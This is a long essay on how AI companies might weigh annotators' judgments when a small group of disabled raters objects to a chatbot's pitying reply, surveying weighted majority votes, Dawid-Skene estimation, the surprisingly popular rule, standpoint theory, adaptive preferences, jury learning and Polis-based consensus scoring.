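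Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse a more cautious rule for short track records, which sets a person's weight at her score minus one half. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 then give weights of 0.3 and 0.1, a ratio of three. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that weights with random errors can still correct the verdict of almost any group whose simple majority would usually be wrong. But prejudice would repeatedly lower the same people's weights, so its errors wouldn't be random.

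Scoring a test also requires correct answers, and on moral questions the two sides may disagree about what those are. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where there may be no correct answer, people can define one as the choice a majority of an infinitely large population would make. On that definition, if most people think the pitying reply is kind, the ten are wrong and their weight should fall. They also suggest letting the experts rate one another's competence. If many of the ninety think disabled people are oversensitive, they would rate the ten low, and the weights would reproduce that testimonial injustice.

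Another approach tries to estimate the answers and the raters' reliability together. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for medical records where the true facts about a patient are unavailable. The method can start from a simple majority vote. It then estimates each rater's errors from the current answers and uses those error estimates to update the answers, as Toloka's software documentation, *DawidSkene*, describes. These two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

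This works well when people agree on what kind of answer a question has. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, five expert and seven mediocre, with three labels for each product. Majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7%. The method's advantage grew to about nine to eleven percentage points when the raters made different errors on different kinds of product, because it estimates separate error rates for each answer.

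Pity is a much less favourable case. Suppose the hundred raters judge 100 replies and all agree about 80 of them. The other 20 express pity, and the ten members object to each of those while the ninety outsiders don't. Starting from the majority's answers, the method estimates that the outsiders are right 100% of the time and the members 80%. If the ten members are right about everything, the true figures are the reverse. But the next step gives them less weight because of their supposed errors, which makes the majority's answers look even more secure. The method assumes that raters err independently, so it treats a shared mistake by ninety people as far less likely than one by ten.

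*Beyond Consensus* (2026) explains that methods of this kind assume one hidden true label for each item and attribute disagreement to unreliable raters. Evidence from hate speech labels suggests that disagreement often has other causes. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words raters highlighted to justify their labels on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who disagreed about the label and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical selections). The raters who disagreed had apparently read the posts just as carefully but used different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

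Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, warned of a similar danger in their own approach, which trains a model to predict each rater's labels separately. A developer could weight those predictions to make the combined result match the majority label more closely. Raters who often disagreed with the majority might then lose all influence, which could leave their groups worse off than under a simple vote.

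*NUTMEG* (2025) found that standard methods estimate a minority's views less accurately the more often the minority disagrees with the majority. It proposes a model that estimates a separate answer for each group while still detecting raters who answer carelessly. The company could use this model to learn that disabled raters find the reply demeaning and others don't, but not which group is right, so the model can't supply the reliability weights either.

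### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec and colleagues found a way to overrule a majority without estimating anyone's reliability. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expected others to answer. Most said yes because they knew it was a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be in the minority, so "no" was more common than people had predicted on average. The "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that is more common than predicted, which here was the correct one.

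To see why this can work, suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say yes if it were not, while 90% would if it were. People who know these figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If only 60% do, that is below the average prediction, so "no" wins even though most people said yes. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote.

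The company could use the rule by asking each rater to predict what share of the panel will call the reply wrong. Suppose the ten have often heard people defend such remarks and predict 15%, while the ninety can hardly imagine an objection and predict 2%. The average prediction is

(10 × 15% + 90 × 2%) / 100 = 3.3%

In fact 10% of the panel calls the reply wrong, so "wrong" is the surprisingly popular answer and the method selects it. The ten don't need extra votes, and the company doesn't need to know who is disabled. Seung told PsyPost that the method remains democratic because it makes no assumption about who has the special knowledge. A non-disabled rater who understood pity well would help the ten in the same way as another disabled rater.

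But the result depends on how much the ninety know about the complaint. If they had read about it and predicted that 20% would object, the average prediction would be 19.5% and the reply would count as acceptable, even though neither the reply nor its effects had changed. Under this rule, a campaign that taught everyone what disabled people think of pity, but persuaded nobody, could make the ten lose.

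Raters can also manipulate the method. If the ninety predict 10% and the ten honestly predict 15%, the average is 10.5%, just above the ten's actual share of 10%, so the ten lose. If the ten predict 0% instead, the average falls to 9% and they win. Prelec and colleagues recognize that this could happen on controversial topics and suggest rewarding people for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

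Moral questions raise a deeper problem for the rule. It works for Philadelphia because more people would say yes if Philadelphia really were the capital. It isn't clear that more people would object to the pitying reply if it really were wrong. The ninety might call it kind either way, because they apply a standard they learned as children. The number of objections would then measure how many people hold a different standard, but not which standard is better. If 10% of raters believed that Roma people deserve insults and everyone else expected only 3% to say so, that view would be surprisingly popular too.

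The rule also requires an alternative that is hard to imagine. Anyone can picture a Pennsylvania with Philadelphia as its capital. But if the reply is demeaning because of what it implies and how it affects people, it would be demeaning in every possible situation where those things stay the same. Raters can more easily imagine that disabled users mind such replies less than the ten do. The rule is therefore better suited to asking whether most disabled users would feel demeaned by the reply, because that answer could vary and the company could later check it with a survey.

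## Evidence on who judges these wrongs more accurately

The accuracy rates of 80% for the ten disabled raters and 60% for the other ninety were only illustrations. Nobody can measure the real rates directly without an agreed answer key.

Researchers have assessed accuracy in several indirect ways. Historians and philosophers often ask whose view later generations came to share. Some studies use independent facts, such as a patient's mood over a week or whether a historical event took place. Much of the research on raters measures how closely outsiders agree with the group that a text may harm. Such studies can show that outsiders judge differently from the group, but not that they judge worse, because the studies count the group's own answers as correct.

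### What later generations concluded about slavery

Almost everyone now thinks slavery was wrong, so by the standard of later consensus enslaved people judged it more accurately than their owners did. In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who has studied how that consensus came about, describes the many volumes in which slaveholders claimed that slaves were happier than wage workers in the northern states. Yet a steady stream of enslaved people escaped to the north, while no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. The slaveholders' factual claim was false, and the evidence against it doesn't depend on what anyone later came to believe about slavery.

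Anderson also points to quieter resistance, such as breaking tools, leaving the plantation without a pass, or killing and eating a pig. Each act showed that somebody did not accept the rules. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) credits resistance by enslaved people, along with persistent activists in Britain, for the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 and of slavery in 1833.

White opponents of slavery were often poor judges of what should replace it. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, wanted women to have equal rights at once but proposed that most people born into slavery stay enslaved for decades. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) sees racial bias in this difference. Anderson also describes how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their work, which led to more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists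 would have. In *The Experiment and Its Challenges*, Gabriel (2023) adds that in the 1840s Black West Indians forced American abolitionists to examine the limits of their ideas about free labour. These abolitionists already accepted that slavery was wrong, but freed people seem to have understood better what ending it required.

The case offers less evidence about who could recognize the wrong. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown thinks that it took little insight to see that slavery was wrong, but that acting on it was rare. He attributes the timing of the British campaign largely to the American Revolution and its aftermath. But some people directly involved in the slave trade did fail to see that it was wrong. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", had been a slave trader and sea captain. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must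 be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

Anderson thinks moral principles are the ones people could accept together, so a group's refusal to accept a rule counts directly against it. But she says that one or two people disliking slavery wouldn't show that it was wrong, whereas hundreds of thousands organizing against it was very strong evidence. By that measure ten labels are weak evidence, and the company would need to know whether disabled people in general reject this kind of pity. Her account fits children and animals less well, because they gained legal protection without mass resistance of their own, so moral views must be able to improve in other ways too.

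### Outvoted groups that now seem wrong

Later consensus is a doubtful standard because the winners help form it. If slaveholders had won for good, many people today might think the abolitionists were wrong. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) tries to avoid this circularity by judging a change by how it came about. If people changed a norm because they reduced their biases or tried out a new way of living, that is a reason to think the new norm is better. She told Examining Ethics that bias correction, like a double-blind drug trial, justifies more confidence in a conclusion but doesn't guarantee that it is true.

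This helps in the case of slavery, where the owners' financial interest was obvious. It helps less with the hundred raters, who may disagree about which of them are biased. The ten could say that the ninety grew up with a prejudice about disability, and the ninety could say that repeated hurt has made the ten suspicious.

The outvoted groups that people remember are also a skewed sample. Lord Stanley, the colonial secretary when Britain abolished slavery, presented abolition as the nation's own decision, and later generations accepted this. Evans (2023), in *Cardinal Newman*, reports that recent scholarship casts doubt on that account. West Indian planters were among those who opposed abolition. They were a small group and knew far more about daily life on a plantation than most of the politicians who outvoted them, but few people now cite them as an example of a minority with first-hand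 knowledge.

The planters were powerful, but many Victorian opponents of vaccination were not, so they are a harder case for the claim that marginalized people judge better. In 1853, when most working men could not vote, Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales. Many working-class parents resisted, and some went to prison because they couldn't or wouldn't pay the fines. They reasonably objected to the penalties, which fell hardest on the poor, and to the risks of the crude methods doctors then used. But many also wrongly insisted that vaccination did nothing to prevent smallpox, so knowing what the law did to their families did not make them good judges of the vaccine.

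Forgetting the cases in which marginalized groups were wrong can badly distort the record. Suppose these groups lost 100 past disputes and were right in 30 of them. If people remember 90% of the cases in which the groups were right and 10% of those in which they were wrong, they will remember 27 of the first and 7 of the second. The groups will then seem to have been right 79% of the time rather than 30%. A company that wanted to base a reliability weight on history would have to list the disputes before looking up who turned out to be right.

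### Disabled people's accounts of their own lives

The chatbot told the user it was so sorry for all she had to go through. This sympathy assumes her life is hard and sad, and researchers can partly test whether people without disabilities are right to assume this.

For *The disability paradox* (1999), the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. About 54% of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have expected them to be miserable. People who rated their lives as poor often mentioned pain, fatigue and loss of control over their bodies.

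In a 1994 study, Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency care staff to imagine living with a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of people who had such an injury said they were glad. Some of the gap may exist because the unhappiest patients had died or refused to take part. In a survey of 714 US physicians that Iezzoni and colleagues published in 2021, 82% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than others.

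In 2005, Riis and colleagues tested whether disabled people are as happy as they say, by comparing 49 people on kidney dialysis with 49 healthy people. For a week, everyone recorded their mood when a small computer prompted them at random times. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy group, who had not expected patients to adapt so well. Judged against these records, the patients also estimated their own average mood quite accurately, while the healthy people underestimated theirs.

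Dialysis is only one condition, and larger studies of disability have found worse outcomes. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used two long-running national surveys to follow people from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by an average of 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations and recovered little. This is consistent with the other findings, because people can lose some happiness and still be much happier than outsiders imagine. The surveys also don't show how much of the loss came from the disability itself and how much from poverty, unemployment or how other people treated them.

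Outsiders can also be too optimistic. *The Consensus Trap* reports that academic and clinical experts frequently overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities understand simplified texts. This mistake could leave readers with leaflets they can't follow. In this case, a comprehension test can settle who is right.

Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability doesn't by itself make people worse off, although living in an ableist society often does. Many disabled people say they value being disabled. Barnes thinks dismissing them can be a testimonial injustice, because listeners reject good evidence when they rely on a stereotype that disability is a tragedy. Someone can accept this without accepting her whole theory, since a person may value her own disability even if disability makes most people's lives harder.

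These findings give the ten an advantage in judging the factual assumption behind the pity, but they don't show that the reply was wrong. One of the ninety could learn that the user is probably quite happy and still think an unnecessary condolence does no harm.

### Adaptive preferences and false consciousness

People sometimes come to want less because they can't have more. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, and it is the main reason to doubt that contented people judge their own situation well. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in a village in southern India that had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme encouraged them to talk about them and demand better.

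The economist Amartya Sen cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Sen didn't conclude that the widows were healthier, since widows were an especially deprived group.

Barnes replies that people can't tell whether a preference is adaptive until they have decided that what the person has accepted is bad. A critic who says that disabled people have merely adapted to a misfortune has assumed that disability is a misfortune. People could once have used the same argument to dismiss a gay man who said he was happy being gay.

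The reply is strong where there is no other evidence, but sometimes other evidence exists. Doctors can check whether a woman is malnourished without asking how content she is. In the dialysis study, the evidence supported the patients' reports, because their moods matched what they said about them. Adaptation can also make a life better. A man who learns to enjoy wheelchair basketball after an accident has adapted, and his enjoyment is as real as anyone's.

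The philosopher Serene Khader is more cautious in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She treats a preference as suspect when it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better conditions and after reflection. She doesn't think that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. Someone may accept a bad bargain because the alternatives are worse, and outsiders may misread her choice unless they ask her. Khader therefore thinks a suspect preference is a reason to talk with the person but doesn't justify overruling her.

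The related Marxist idea of false consciousness is that oppressed people accept beliefs that help keep them oppressed. Engelstad (2025), in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, cites the psychologist John Jost's estimate that 40% to 50% of members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show implicit bias against their own group. Poor people, for instance, often have more favourable automatic reactions to rich people than to other poor people. A surprisingly large number of people in disadvantaged groups also hold beliefs that justify the existing order.

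Engelstad gives several reasons for this. Someone struggling to get through the day may have no energy left to question how society works. People can also find a comforting explanation easier to bear than the truth. She quotes the philosopher Susan Brison, who survived a sexual assault and observed that victims may blame themselves because it is less painful than believing that such an attack could happen at any time. Engelstad also describes "epistemic hopelessness", in which people whose efforts have always failed stop seeing any point in trying to understand their situation.

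A test of automatic associations measures something different from a considered judgment about a chatbot's reply, so Jost's figures don't mean that half of the ten are unreliable. Engelstad also discusses evidence that an individual's implicit biases vary from one test to the next, although the average for a group stays fairly stable. The company therefore couldn't use one test to work out which of its raters to trust. Engelstad concludes that marginalized people reliably gain their advantage through collective effort, which is close to the achievement thesis.

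If false consciousness affects the ten, it should usually make them object too little. A disabled rater who has learned to be grateful for sympathy will probably mark the pitying reply as acceptable. Someone who thinks that adaptation is common therefore has a reason to trust the ten's approvals less, but no reason to trust their objections less. (A rater may also have become too quick to object, but that is a different failing and needs its own evidence.)

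A company could abuse this to explain away every disabled rater who disagrees with it. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers judged the fairness of a skincare advertisement that promised "flawless fairness". One Black woman objected that it treated darker skin as inferior. Another said it made her feel good, because she was unhappy with how her skin looked and felt. A critic might see false consciousness in the second answer, perhaps rightly, but the woman had described her own feelings accurately, and nobody had asked her what she thought of the first woman's objection.

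### Knowledge of history and of other people's feelings

Psychologists have tested some of the reasons marginalized people might judge these wrongs more accurately. In 2013 Nelson, Adams and Salter asked whether white Americans see less racism today because they know less about racism in the past. They gave white students at a Midwestern university and Black students at two historically Black universities a list of statements about history, some describing real events and others describing events the researchers had made up.

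The invented events matter because a person who believes every story of racism would get all the true ones right. The researchers used a measure from signal detection theory that corrects for this:

d′ = z(share of true events accepted) − z(share of invented events accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who accepts 80% of the true events and 30% of the invented ones has a d′ of about 1.4, as does someone who accepts 95% and 61%. The second person is more inclined to believe claims of racism but no better at distinguishing true events from invented ones.

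Black students did better on this measure of historical knowledge and also perceived more racism in the present. The difference in knowledge statistically explained part of the difference in perception. In a 2019 follow-up experiment by Bonam and colleagues, white Americans who learned about the government's role in creating Black ghettos then perceived more racism than a comparison group.

Only the history test could be scored against known correct answers, so we can't conclude that people who saw more racism in the present saw it more accurately, though people who know what happened have better evidence to work with. The Black students had also chosen universities where they were more likely to study this history. This and the later experiment suggest that much of the advantage comes from knowledge other people could learn. The company could give its ninety outsiders a short history of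 how charities and newspapers have used pity for disabled people, then ask them again.

The evidence that having power makes people worse at reading others is weaker. Standpoint theorists expect people with less power to pay closer attention to others, as Hegel's bondsman does with his master. In 2006 Galinsky and colleagues asked students to remember a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them, and then to draw the letter E on their foreheads. About a third of those who remembered having power drew it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. But in 2016 Many Labs 3, a replication project with more than 3,000 participants, failed to reproduce an effect of power on perspective-taking from the same paper.

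The evidence on social class is similar. Kraus, Côté and Keltner reported in 2010 that people from lower social classes were better at recognizing emotions in faces and in conversation. Deveney and colleagues didn't find this pattern in larger samples in 2018. A 2015 meta-analysis by Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu found that links between social rank and accuracy in reading people were generally small and varied by type of study. The company should not count a general talent for reading people among its reasons to trust the ten. They may still have learned to recognize pity in particular, which none of these studies tested.

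### Raters whom researchers score against the target group

Whether outsiders see more or less harm than the target group can depend on the group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. For content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, disagreements in the two directions were more balanced.

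The paper calls one kind of disagreement "missed harm" and the other "amplified harm", and suggests that Americans' greater sensitivity towards some groups may lead outsiders to overestimate the harm. Those terms assume that insiders are right. They may be, for example because they recognize a joke their own friends would make, but the ratings would also fit if some insiders have heard so much worse that they no longer react.

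Whichever is correct, a company that gave extra weight to target groups to make its chatbot more careful could make it less careful, because on content about women the extra weight would lower the average toxicity rating. That might be good, since people could then discuss their own lives with the chatbot without setting off a filter, but it isn't what people usually have in mind when they ask for more weight.

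An older study, described in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), also found outsiders objecting too often. Zeerak Waseem compared feminist and antiracist activists with unscreened amateurs, and the amateurs were more likely to mislabel content as racist or sexist. Calling those labels mistakes assumes that the activists' judgment is the standard. Waseem also chose the experts for their activism, so the result supports giving weight to people who have thought hard about oppression more strongly than giving weight to everyone in a group.

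Beliefs can matter within a group of raters too. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. The result is some evidence about accuracy, because most people would accept that prejudice against a group makes someone a worse judge of insults to it. It supports giving less weight to prejudiced raters of any race, but it doesn't show that an unprejudiced white rater deserves less weight than a Black one.

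The most direct claim about accuracy comes from a study by Wallace and colleagues, which *The Consensus Trap* cites as showing that people with direct lived experience were significantly more accurate than paid crowd workers on tasks in their own domain. The review also cites the study as evidence that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers, because they care about the task and aren't rushing to earn money. If the people with lived experience were also the volunteers, either their experience or their motivation could explain the result. To separate the two, researchers would have to pay both groups the same or use only volunteers.

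### Recruiting for experience and asking about it

The company found its ten disabled raters through a box on a form. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested how much that kind of recruitment changes the results. They collected 1,040 judgments from 104 raters in the United States and Canada. Each rater scored ten short posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). According to their profiles, half of the raters had relevant lived experience. For the posts on religion, for example, this half belonged to minority faiths, and the others were Christian or had no religion.

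The researchers designed the posts to divide the two groups. None contained slurs, and each could pass as an ordinary opinion, but someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly read it differently. The two groups' harm ratings still did not differ significantly (p = .61). If there were no real difference between such groups, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 61% of the time. Raters with lived experience did say that the posts felt more relevant to them, with an average rating of 3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.97 for the other raters.

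If two groups give the same average rating, no weighting of them can change the overall average. But this result doesn't prove that the groups' true averages are the same. With 52 people in each group, a study has less than about an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than roughly half a standard deviation. The categories were also broad. A Buddhist rater belongs to a minority faith but might know little about what people say to Muslims. Phutane and colleagues, who asked disabled people about comments on disability, did find a gap.

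Asking participants about their own experience had a clearer effect than recruiting people who had relevant experience. Before rating any posts, 60 of the 104 participants read about a situation, such as a boycott of a bakery that celebrated a minority religious holiday, and had a short conversation with a chatbot about how it related to their own lives. Another model turned the conversation into a first-person story, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without these steps.

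| | No conversation | Conversation first |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Ratings of "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Ratings of "not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.111 | 0.066 |

Harm ratings rose somewhat more among the raters whom the researchers had not recruited for lived experience (0.40 points, compared with 0.28 among those they had). These raters drew on whatever experience they had, and some who judged posts about gender wrote about their class or the region where they grew up. In a sample of 240 written explanations, the share that relied on the rater's own position rose from 21% to 51%, while the share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%.

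Munir and colleagues hold that hate speech has no standard of correctness independent of the people who judge it, so they don't claim that the conversation made raters more accurate. The raters may have noticed harm they would otherwise have missed, or they may have guessed that the researchers wanted higher scores. Munir and colleagues think the fall in agreement counts against the second explanation, because if all the raters had been trying to please the researchers, the scores should have become more alike. But agreement could also have fallen because only some raters tried to please the researchers.

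The average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 for posts on religion but barely changed for posts on gender, though the gender ratings became more varied. Some people used their experience to argue that a post was harmless. The researchers wrote all 30 posts with a model's help and chose unusually hard cases, so they expect the effect to be smaller on ordinary content.

This suggests that the company could ask all hundred raters about times when somebody pitied them, and only then show them the chatbot's reply. Many of the ninety have been ill, poor or bereaved, and may remember disliking being pitied. If they then changed their answers, there would be less need to give the ten extra weight. If they didn't, the company would at least know that the disagreement remained after it had tried to get the ninety to think about it from the other side.

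Arzberger and colleagues tried a different version with 30 crowd workers, five of whom they later interviewed. The workers highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair and explained which parts of their identity had shaped that impression. One Black woman had rated a job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly. A white man admitted that he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities. The study didn't measure whether people's judgments improved overall, but anyone could check the requirement the woman noticed by reading the advertisement.

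This kind of reflection can be unpleasant. A man of white and Black Caribbean descent said that remembering his childhood could be "a little bit emotional", and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Some workers wrote almost nothing, and one wrote only "Women". If the company asked its ten disabled raters to recall years of pity before each batch of replies, their job would be harder than that of most of the ninety, and the company ought to pay them more or let them skip the reflection.

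## AI systems that depart from majority judgment

Fazelpour and Fleisher apply standpoint theory to how companies build AI systems. In one of their examples, a Black woman in the United States who has the relevant standpoint may recognize that "strong Black woman", a seemingly positive label, can be a harmful stereotype. The chatbot's remark that the wheelchair user is an inspiration also sounds like a compliment, so most of the hundred raters could easily miss what is wrong with it.

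Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnerships with community leaders and experts, civil society organizations and advocacy groups, where people are more likely to have thought about ableism with others. They would not advise the company simply to hire more disabled raters. Raters who have had no chance to do this thinking may lack the standpoint, and the company might then believe it had included a perspective that was still missing. Forming partnerships follows the achievement thesis more closely than selecting raters by the identity they report on a form. The company would still need several partners, to avoid relying on one group's shared mistakes.

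They also want raters to interact, or at least to read one another's reasons. Suppose one person testing a chatbot notices that an answer would expose someone's identity if a reader combined it with another dataset. If nobody else knows about that dataset, she will look like a careless outlier in a vote unless the others can read her reason and check it. Reasons could also show the company that a judgment rests on bad evidence, or that several people reached the same conclusion for different reasons.

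Fazelpour and Fleisher mention that assessments of people's reasons could feed into methods that weight judgments by reliability, but they don't say how much a standpoint should count against a large majority. They also say that not every minority position deserves preservation. They give more specific advice on how a chatbot should present disagreement to users. It should give competing views equal space if they are equally justified, and space in proportion to their support if there is a justified consensus. To apply this to pity, the company would already have to know how well justified each side is.

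### Predicting what the target group would say

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system that looks for texts on which the target group, the people a text may harm, disagrees with everyone else. It works in three steps:

1. One model reads the text and names the group or groups it could harm.
2. Another model predicts how each rater would score the text, using the rater's demographic details and answers to a survey about life online.
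3. The system picks out the raters who belong to the target group and reports their predicted scores.

The training data consisted of online comments, each scored by five people from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). A model given only the text was off by 0.88 points on average when predicting individual scores. Adding the information about raters cut this error by 22%, to 0.69. It also cut the error by 33% in predicting how much raters would disagree, and by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59, in predicting the target group's average score.

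These gains are in predicting what people will say, and predicting a bigot's ratings perfectly would not make the bigot a good judge. The error of 0.59 is also large compared with the differences the system has to find. The gap Phutane and colleagues measured between disabled and non-disabled raters would be about 0.4 on this scale. Some of the error is probably noise, though, because each comment had five raters, so the target group's "average" must often have come from one or two people.

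Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for consulting the target group. Its members are the people most affected, and they probably have the most relevant experience. The system calculates neither the group's stakes nor its reliability, so it would produce the same output if only one of these reasons were true.

How much say the ten disabled raters get therefore depends on what the company does with the prediction. If it replaces the majority's label with the group's predicted score, the ten decide the matter, which is a form of deference. Fleisig and colleagues suggest flagging the disagreement for human moderators, so that the ten's predicted judgment prompts an investigation instead. They also warn against using predictions instead of recruiting more people from the groups concerned.

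The system as built could not have helped the ten, because the demographic details that Fleisig and colleagues list don't include disability. It also used RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are very small by today's standards. In a sample of 100 comments, the first step identified exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. A current model would probably do much better at that step, but it would still need disabled people's ratings to learn what they think.

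Information beyond group membership was also useful. A model given only raters' race, which social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem did about as well as one given their full demographic details. NUTMEG, the 2025 method that estimates a separate answer for each group, continues this line of work.

### Allotting seats on a jury

In Gordon, Patel and colleagues' (2022) *Jury Learning*, the developer chooses openly whose judgments will count. The method first trains a model to predict how each rater would score any new comment. The developer then sets the make-up of a twelve-person jury, for example by reserving four seats for Black women. The system randomly draws raters who fit this description, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this for 100 juries of the same make-up and returns the median of the 100 averages.

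Reserving jury seats for a group is another way of giving its members more weight. If the company reserved three of the twelve seats for disabled people, they would have a quarter of the say, the same as if it had tripled the weight of the ten. Reserving six seats would be equivalent to counting each of them nine times. If the jurors voted yes or no and all the disabled jurors voted against everyone else, the disabled jurors would need seven seats to win.

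The company could also vary the seats by topic. Another tool finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so the company could at least see how much its answer depended on its choice of jurors.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people found among the original raters, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, the juries' verdicts on whether a comment was toxic differed from a standard classifier's 13.6% of the time. The comments whose verdicts differed were more contested. Two random raters disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

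A changed verdict is not necessarily better. Some of the changes may have come from the prediction method, because the standard classifier made larger errors even with an ordinary mix of raters.

The moderators gave different reasons for raising or lowering a group's share of the jury. Seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge, six mentioned marginalization or past harm, and four mentioned whether the sample comments targeted the group. Three considered whether a group would agree with other groups about what is toxic, which comes close to choosing jurors for the verdicts they are expected to give. A group may therefore receive seats because of its knowledge, its stakes or neither, and the jury's final make-up doesn't show which. Gordon and colleagues want organizations to publish the make-up of their juries so that others can challenge it.

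The method also gives some support to the distinction between membership and standpoint. A standard classifier missed individual scores by 0.90 points on average. Knowing the groups a rater belonged to reduced the error to 0.81, and knowing the rater's own record reduced it to 0.61. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from information about the rater that her group membership didn't supply.

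A group with a quarter of the seats may still get its way in less than a quarter of disputes. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) shows that when a system averages people's priorities, a minority has less than proportional influence on the resulting choices. Suppose the ninety care only about comfort and the ten only about independence. The average gives comfort a weight of 0.9 and independence a weight of 0.1, so the system sides with the ten only when one reply's advantage in independence is more than nine times the other's advantage in comfort. If both advantages vary at random and to the same extent, this happens in about 7% of the cases where the two groups disagree. Tripling the ten's weight, which gives them a quarter of the total, raises the figure to about 20%.

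The same paper proves that a majority can cancel a minority's influence by misreporting its own views. With the scores from Phutane and colleagues, the honest average was 6.29. If the ninety reported 6.08 instead of their true 6.19, the average would fall to 6.19, the result they wanted. If the ten had triple weight, the ninety could still get 6.19 by reporting 5.87. The ninety would have to coordinate and know roughly what the ten would report, so this is a greater danger in an organized public consultation than among paid raters working alone.

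### Agreement across opinion clusters

Polis, an online platform founded in 2014, looks for statements that people with different views all accept. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) explains that participants submit statements of up to 140 characters, and others can agree, disagree or pass, but can't reply. Polis then groups people into clusters by how similarly they voted and finds the statements that are well supported in every cluster.

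In 2023 Anthropic used Polis for Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped to draft a constitution for a chatbot. Statements earned their place by a score that multiplies the rates of agreement in the clusters. Leaving out a small correction for clusters with few votes, the score for two clusters is

score = (share agreeing in cluster 1) × (share agreeing in cluster 2)

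Suppose a hundred people form a cluster of ninety and a cluster of ten:

| Statement | Agree, cluster of 90 | Agree, cluster of 10 | Agree, everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort any user who mentions a disability | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Offer sympathy only when a user seems to want it | 70% | 80% | 71% | 0.56 |
| Never praise users for ordinary activities | 20% | 100% | 28% | 0.20 |

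The second statement ranks higher even though more people agree with the first. A small cluster can therefore keep a popular statement out of the constitution, but it can't get a statement in by itself. If the ten and the ninety unanimously took opposite sides on the pitying reply, a statement allowing it and a statement forbidding it would both score zero, and the constitution would include neither. The company would then have to settle the question some other way.

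The clusters are groups of people who vote alike, and these may not be marginalized groups. If the main division among a hundred people were political, the ten disabled people might fall evenly into two clusters of fifty. If those ten opposed a statement that pitying replies are fine and everyone else supported it, the statement would win 90% in each cluster and score 0.81. The ten would have no more power than in a simple vote. A cluster of people hostile to Roma people could also block a rule against anti-Roma insults, because the score doesn't measure what voters know about an issue or how much they have at stake.

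Two of the statements that failed in 2023 because the clusters disagreed were that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A rule that rewards agreement between opposing camps tends to exclude any principle that one camp sees as favouring the other, whether or not the principle is correct.

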